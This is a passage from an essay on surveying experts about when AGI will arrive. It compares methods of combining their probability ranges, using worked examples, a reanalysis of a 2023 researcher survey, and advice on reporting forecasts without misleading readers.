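| Overlap | Narrow ranges in a group that disagrees | Giving huge ranges, or copying each other | Truth, but only that some ranges must miss |
| Movement | Overreaction, underreaction and unearned confidence | Never revising | Coherence over time |
| Near-term and conditional questions | Wrong expectations about the next few years, and broken promises to revise | Choosing easy questions | Truth about the near term, and coherence |
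| Reciprocal scoring | Lack of effort or knowledge | Colluding, or guessing the popular answer | Agreement |
| A later panel's opinion | Wrong expectations about what experts will conclude | Voting to suit one's own forecast | Truth, if the panel judges correctly |

A close-knit group of experts could share a range that is much too narrow and still do well on most of these checks. Their ranges would overlap, they would predict each other's answers easily, and if they rarely changed their minds, they would also pass the movement test. Near-term questions are the most likely to reveal the problem, because AI progress doesn't depend on what the group believes. People outside the group should write those questions, since they have less reason to choose events that its members already expect.

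## Combining many ranges and reporting the result

An official who reads a survey of AI experts usually wants one range instead of several hundred. The organisers therefore have to combine the experts' curves, and their choice of method can move the ends of the combined range by decades. They also have to describe the result so that readers don't misinterpret it.

### Four ways to combine curves

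Suppose two forecasters each give a bell curve for the year AGI arrives. Forecaster A's is centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of three years, and forecaster B's is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years.

*Probability averaging* averages the probabilities that AGI will have arrived by a given year. A gives 95% by 2035 and B gives 7%, so the average is 51%. Repeating this for every year produces a new curve, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool.

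*Quantile averaging* averages the years at each probability. A's 10% quantile is 2026.2 and B's is 2037.2, so the combined 10% quantile is 2031.7. On a chart of cumulative probability with years along the bottom, this method averages the curves horizontally, while probability averaging averages them vertically.

The *geometric mean of odds* method converts each probability to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With two forecasters, it then multiplies their odds and takes the square root. Forecaster A gives a 99.96% chance that AGI will arrive by 2040 (odds of about 2,300), and forecaster B gives 16% (odds of 0.19). Their combined odds are about 21, a probability of 95%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 58%.

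| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Forecaster B | 2037 | 2050 | 2063 |
| Probability averaging | 2027 | 2035 | 2058 |
| Quantile averaging | 2032 | 2040 | 2048 |
| Geometric mean of odds, year by year | 2029 | 2035 | 2039 |

The fourth method is to take the *median* forecaster's answer at each quantile, which can differ from the average only if there are at least three forecasters. If a third forecaster, C, has a curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, C is in the middle at the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, so the median gives C's own 80% range, 2029 to 2041. Moving the centre of B's curve from 2050 to 2090 wouldn't change the median. This protects the result from a typing error by B, but it also loses important information if B has good evidence for the later date.

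### What happens to disagreement

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two averages always have the same mean, which is 2040 for A and B, and that quantile averaging always gives the lower variance. The difference comes mainly from how the two methods treat disagreement. With probability averaging,

combined variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

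A's variance is 9 and B's is 100, so the average variance, which measures the uncertainty within their individual forecasts, is 54.5. Their means are each ten years from 2040, so the variance of the means, which measures their disagreement, is 100. The total variance is 154.5, and disagreement accounts for 65% of it.

For bell curves, quantile averaging takes the average of the means and of the standard deviations, which here gives a curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 6.5 years. Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the width of this curve doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are. If B's curve were centred on 2130, the combined 80% range would run from 2072 to 2088, when neither forecaster thinks AGI has any real chance of arriving. Even in the original example, A gives only a 29% chance that AGI arrives within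 the combined 80% range of 2032 to 2048, and B gives a 40% chance.

Whether to keep the disagreement between forecasts depends on its cause. For cases where nobody can check the outcomes, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that probability averaging is appropriate if the forecasts represent different possible futures, because it keeps them all. If the forecasts are noisy attempts to describe the same future, quantile averaging is better because it cancels the noise.

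Howerton and colleagues illustrated this with simulated epidemics. In one case, some models assumed that immunity wears off and others assumed that it doesn't. Most simulated outbreaks caused either 500 to 1,000 cases or 1,500 to 2,000, counting reinfections, but quantile averaging put a large share of its probability between those two ranges. Probability averaging scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. In forecasts of the epidemic's peak size, the models differed mainly in how fast they assumed the disease spread. When the true speed was the average of the models' assumed speeds, quantile averaging scored better on 71% of outcomes.

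The geometric mean of odds raises a different dispute, over how much to trust extreme probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, averaging forecasts of 1% and 10% gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. Supporters of the geometric mean consider this a strength, since somebody who says 0.1% claims to have much stronger evidence than somebody who says 1%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this kind of pooling as averaging the experts' evidence.

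The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean instead. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and each is equally likely to be the one to believe, the probability is 5.5%. This argument seems stronger for AI dates, because people's extreme quantiles are the least reliable part of their forecasts. The geometric mean gives A's near-certainty of arrival by 2040 so much weight that the combined 80% range ends in 2039, although B gives AGI an even chance of arriving after 2050. The term "geometric mean" is also ambiguous, because Cooke's "geometric averaging" multiplies the probabilities of arrival *in* each year instead of *by* each year, which would give A and B a combined range of 2026 to 2037.

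### Why the average of good forecasts is too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters who don't always agree gives a distribution that is too wide. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this result to forecasts of when something will happen, and forecasts of AI's arrival are of this kind.

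Suppose the date of AGI is 2040, plus or minus some years that depend on chips and some that depend on algorithms. The two effects are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. One forecaster knows exactly what will happen with chips and nothing about algorithms, and the other knows the reverse. Both are calibrated, with standard deviations of five years. Someone with both pieces of knowledge could name the exact date, so the combined range should be narrower than either forecaster's, but averaging their probabilities makes it wider.

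The table shows how often 80% ranges would contain the date if the same forecasters were overprecise and gave ranges half as wide as they should be.

| | Each forecaster alone | Quantile averaging | Probability averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasters | 80% | 93% | 96% |
| Ranges half as wide as they should be | 48% | 64% | 80% |

With calibrated forecasters, both averages are too wide. This agrees with *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), which finds that combining quantiles gives better calibration than combining probabilities, but still not satisfactory. With overprecise forecasters, probability averaging is almost exactly right, because the disagreement it adds makes up for the uncertainty the forecasters left out. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the method has succeeded so often in practice.

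The two errors cancel exactly only because of the numbers in the example. If both forecasters had relied on the same evidence about chips, they would have given identical ranges, and any average of those would still contain the date only 48% of the time. Adding forecasters who disagree more can also make the combined range too wide. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), seeking out diverse forecasters may improve the best guess but worsen the range around it.

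Gneiting and Ranjan note that, ideally, one would combine what the forecasters know instead of their forecasts. This is a reason to let panelists forecasting AI exchange evidence before giving their final ranges, so that someone who knows about chips can share that knowledge with someone who knows about algorithms.

### The record of each method

Cooke compared quantile averaging with probability averaging on the 49 expert studies already used to test performance weights. Quantile averages failed the calibration test in Cooke's classical model at the 5% level in 28 studies, while equally weighted probability averages failed in two. In one study with 20 test questions, the quantile average scored about 0.0000000002 and the probability average 0.88. Cooke found no way to predict such failures without knowing the answers to the test questions.

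This is strong evidence that averaging experts' quantiles often gives ranges that are too narrow. It is much weaker evidence that averaging their probabilities gives ranges of the right width, because most of the studies had only 10 to 15 test questions. If ten true values all fell inside the 90% ranges, five above the medians and five below, the calibration score would be about 0.55, even if the ranges were far too wide.

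Lichtendahl and colleagues found that quantile averaging beat probability averaging on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a survey of American economists. These economists forecast the same quantities repeatedly, which may leave less overprecision for probability averaging to offset.

The largest recent comparisons come from forecasting hubs, where teams submit predictions of disease outbreaks to a common database. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) review the results in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*. For forecasts a few weeks ahead, probability averaging tends to give ranges that are too wide. For longer-term predictions of COVID-19, where the individual models were more overconfident, the best method was a *trimmed* probability average, which leaves out the highest and lowest probabilities and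 averages the rest.

Trimming is a compromise between the plain average and the median, which trims everything except the middle. It suits panels whose forecasts vary widely. If forecasters agree closely but are too confident, Howerton and colleagues recommend dropping the central values and averaging the outer ones instead. An organiser would have to know which kind of panel they had, and a close-knit group of AI forecasters could easily be both in agreement and overconfident.

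Combining forecasts by taking their median rather than their mean protects against occasional bad failures. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) found that, in American data, the equally weighted mean and the median scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean sometimes failed badly. However, the median's forecasts of case numbers tended to be too low, which made them less well calibrated.

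The case for probability averaging is stronger the further ahead people forecast and the more overconfident they are. AI arrival dates lie much further ahead than anything the hubs have tested, which is a reason to prefer the method but doesn't prove it will work.

### Which method suits AI dates

Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive resembles the dispute over immunity in the simulated epidemics. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, AGI may arrive around 2030, and if it doesn't, perhaps around 2050. Averaging the two dates gives 2040, which neither side expects. Other disagreement is closer to noise. People give round numbers such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and different forms of the question gave dates for HLMI 17 years apart.

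Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement is noise, but organisers could start by asking the same people again a month later. If little has happened in AI and someone's median moves from 2040 to 2048, the change is mostly noise. Disagreement that remains after averaging each person's answers is more likely to be real, though the form of the question can still affect it.

Forecasts that share a model should be combined differently from forecasts based on rival theories. Howerton and colleagues suggest that it may be best to use one method within a group of similar forecasts and another between groups. The AI Futures Project's three forecasters all used the same equations in August 2026, so one might average their quantiles first. That would give an 80% range for the Automated Coder from early 2027 to mid-2050. The combined forecast could then count as one forecast, instead of three,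 in a probability average with forecasts made by other methods.

Quantile averaging works poorly for open-ended dates. If one forecaster gives AGI more than a 10% chance of never arriving, that forecaster has no 90% quantile, so the group average has none either. Very distant dates also distort the average. In the 2023 survey, a few enormous answers pushed the average date for a 90% chance of HLMI hundreds of thousands of years into the future. Probability averaging can handle both kinds of answer. If one forecaster gives "never" 15% and another gives it 5%, the combined figure is 10%.

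The geometric mean of odds also works poorly on survey data. Many people give 0% or 100%, or have fitted curves that come extremely close to those values, and a single 0% among ordinary answers makes the combined probability 0%. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme probabilities with less extreme ones, and the results roughly matched the ordinary average when every probability below 10% was raised to 10% and every one above 90% was lowered to 90%. That is a drastic change, since the survey had asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

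*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) offers a method between the two averages that combines forecasts diagonally across the chart. Past outcomes could be used to choose the best angle, but there are none for AGI. The most defensible choice is to publish the probability average as the main result and the median as a check on it.

### The 2023 survey, combined again

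Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey shows how much the combined dates can change when the answers stay the same. Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities and kept HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation) separate. Adamczewski took the median and merged the two questions, giving each equal weight.

| Combined forecast | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
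| Occupations, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues' own 50% date for occupations was 2116.) Adamczewski also fitted more flexible curves, but these made little difference.

The two main changes had different effects, and we can use the table to separate them. Suppose we merge the questions but keep averaging probabilities. In 2047, the curve for tasks is at 50%, so the merged curve must be above 20%. In 2110, the curves are at 80% and 50%, so the merged curve is at only 65% and reaches 80% later. If we draw straight lines between the published points, the merged curve reaches 50% in about 2080. The real curves probably rise faster at first, so the true date is likely somewhat earlier.

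Merging alone therefore accounts for most of the move from 2047 to the 2070s. Taking the median instead of the average then narrows the range, moving the 20% date later, to 2048, and the 80% date earlier, from some time after 2110 to 2103. On every question Adamczewski examined, the median gave lower probabilities than the average in the early years and higher ones later, so it produced a more confident forecast.

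A more confident forecast isn't necessarily a better one. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer in both directions. The median can also be unstable when opinion is divided. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, many researchers gave probabilities near zero and many others near 100%. If 51 of 100 people say 0% and 49 say 100%, the median is 0%. If two people then switch from 0% to 100%, the median jumps to 100%, while the average moves only from 49% to 51%.

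Merging the questions is easier to defend, because the two events ought to happen at about the same time. Adamczewski argues that people will remember only one headline figure, and that separate results let them choose whichever they prefer. Nearly all the articles that quoted a date from the survey left out the later one. But the merged date of 2073 hides how heavily the researchers' answers depended on whether they were thinking about tasks or occupations. Anyone who publishes the merged figure should put the two separate ones beside it.

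### Four bands that look alike

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel pools its experts' curves in a way that preserves their disagreement. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% from disagreement between experts. If the curves are roughly bell-shaped, a pooled range is about 1.43 times as wide as a typical expert's (1 ÷ √0.49 ≈ 1.43).

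A chart of such a survey could show any of four bands around the combined forecast. Suppose 400 experts give middle dates that average 2050. Each expert's own curve has a standard deviation of ten years, and so do the middle dates.

| Band on the chart | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% bootstrap band | How precisely the survey measured the average date | 2049–2051 |
| Middle half of the experts' medians | Disagreement between experts | 2043–2057 |
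| Median of the experts' 25% and 75% quantiles | A typical expert's own uncertainty | 2043–2057 |
| Pooled 50% range | Uncertainty and disagreement together | 2040–2060 |

Only the last band shows when AGI will probably arrive according to the panel as a whole, which is what an official is likely to ask. The second and third bands cover the same years here only because disagreement and uncertainty are equal in this example.

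The bootstrap band is the easiest to misread. Researchers repeatedly draw a new random sample from the people who answered and recompute the average to see how much it varies. Earlier reports on the surveys of AI researchers put a 95% bootstrap band around the combined curve, and Adamczewski thinks some casual readers may have mistaken it for the range of expert opinion. A band that held 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski's own chart shades the middle half of the individual curves, which runs from a probability of 1% to 60% by 2048.

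The panel's AGI forecast can be misread in a different way. Its dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 are medians of the experts' separate answers, so the range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's uncertainty if AGI arrives this century, and leaves out disagreement among them. If disagreement matters as much for this question as it does on average, the pooled 50% range would be about 37 years wide instead of 26. To prevent a related confusion, Murphy and colleagues note in a caption that lines showing the spread of experts' medians "are not confidence intervals".

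Pooling can't correct an error that most of a panel shares. Widening the experts' 50% range for the 2027 FrontierMath score by a factor of 1.43 gives 31% to 77%, which still excludes the 94% that models have already reached.

### When a range becomes a single year

News reports often reduce a range to one date. The AI Futures Project lists several mistakes in articles about its forecasts. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group was confident a major AI milestone would arrive in 2027, although *AI 2027* stressed its uncertainty several times. Some articles compared the group's old *mode*, the single most likely year, with a new median. Others attributed forecasts made with Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo, because the group's website showed Lifland's forecasts by default.

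Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't. According to Ord's essay, published by Forethought, Kokotajlo's latest curve peaks in 2028 but has a median of 2030. A reporter who quoted the peak one month and the median the next would report a two-year delay, though the forecast had stayed the same. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the time of the peak, so the most likely year was much too early to use as a prediction.

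The group accepts part of the blame because it hadn't prominently published its old medians or new modes. It has since added a paragraph on uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027* and changed the website's default. Ord still expects some damage, because when 2027 passes, people may dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone else who worries about AI, for a prediction they never made.

Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve, even in the shortest summary. For the merged survey, those could be a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Giving both dates makes it harder for readers to treat the forecast as a deadline.

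### Whether a very wide range is any use

Ord argues that most people should have broad ranges for the arrival of transformative AI. Well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must think their equally capable peers almost never see more clearly than they do. Many of those peers also have broad ranges themselves. Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years from now, with a median of 2038. Ord also considers it reasonable to mix the curves of the forecasters Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, which amounts to probability averaging.

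One objection to a range like "3 to 100 years" is that it can't guide any decision. An official can't prepare equally for 2029 and 2126, and may conclude that the experts know nothing. The objection has some force, because a range can be wider than the evidence justifies. Disagreement between peers is a reason to widen one's range, but it doesn't show by how much, and some of the disagreement may come from careless answers or different definitions of AI.

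Most decisions depend on the probability of arrival by a particular date, which even a wide probability distribution provides. Suppose a government could spend $20 million now on emergency plans that would prevent $200 million of damage if AGI arrived by 2030. The plans are worth their cost if the probability of AGI by 2030 is above 10%, whether the late end of the range is 2060 or 2126.

How the forecasts are combined can matter more than the width of the range. Averaging A's and B's probabilities gives a 26% chance of AGI by 2030, taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 13%, and averaging their quantiles gives 6%. The emergency plans are worthwhile at 26% or 13%, but not at 6%. If they cost only $5 million, they would be worthwhile at all three. Howerton and colleagues recommend this kind of check because it shows whether the choice of method affects the decision.

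A broad range can also justify slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect, and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would be in time in about four cases out of five. Someone with the same range could still reasonably spend most of their effort preparing for an early arrival, if they think it would be more dangerous or that their work would make more difference then. The choice depends on both the probabilities and what is at stake in each case.

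Ord warns officials not to treat a wide range as permission to pick a convenient date within it. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the danger just because the experts also consider it credible that nothing will happen.

### A model report

A good report shows the combined forecast, the disagreement behind it and the effect of the method. Suppose 30 forecasters fall into three groups of ten, and everyone in a group gives the same answers.

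| AGI arrives by the end of | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 10% | 2% | 14% | 10% |
| 2035 | 60% | 25% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| 2040 | 75% | 40% | 10% | 42% | 40% |
| 2050 | 85% | 60% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 2070 | 92% | 75% | 40% | 69% | 75% |
| 2100 | 95% | 85% | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Never | 2% | 5% | 20% | 9% | 5% |

The organisers could report these answers as follows:

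| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | AGI is an AI system on general sale that outperforms strong professionals on 90% of non-physical work tasks |
| Date and participants | 1–14 December 2026; 30 of the 50 people invited took part |
| Question | Probability of arrival by each of six years, and of "never" |
| Combined forecast | 10% by 2029, 25% by 2034, 50% by 2047, 75% by 2087; no 90% date before 2100 |
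| Never | 9%, with a further 11% for arrival after 2100 |
| Disagreement | For arrival by 2040, ten people said 75%, ten said 40% and ten said 10% |
| Method | Average of probabilities, equal weights, straight lines between the years asked about |
| Alternative method | Median: 10% by 2030, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 75% by 2070; 5% for "never" |

The choice of method barely changes the early dates, but it moves the 75% date by 17 years. A one-sentence summary should therefore leave out that date. It could state that the panel gives AGI about a one in four chance of arriving by 2035 and a 15% to 20% chance of not arriving by 2100, and that its members disagree widely.
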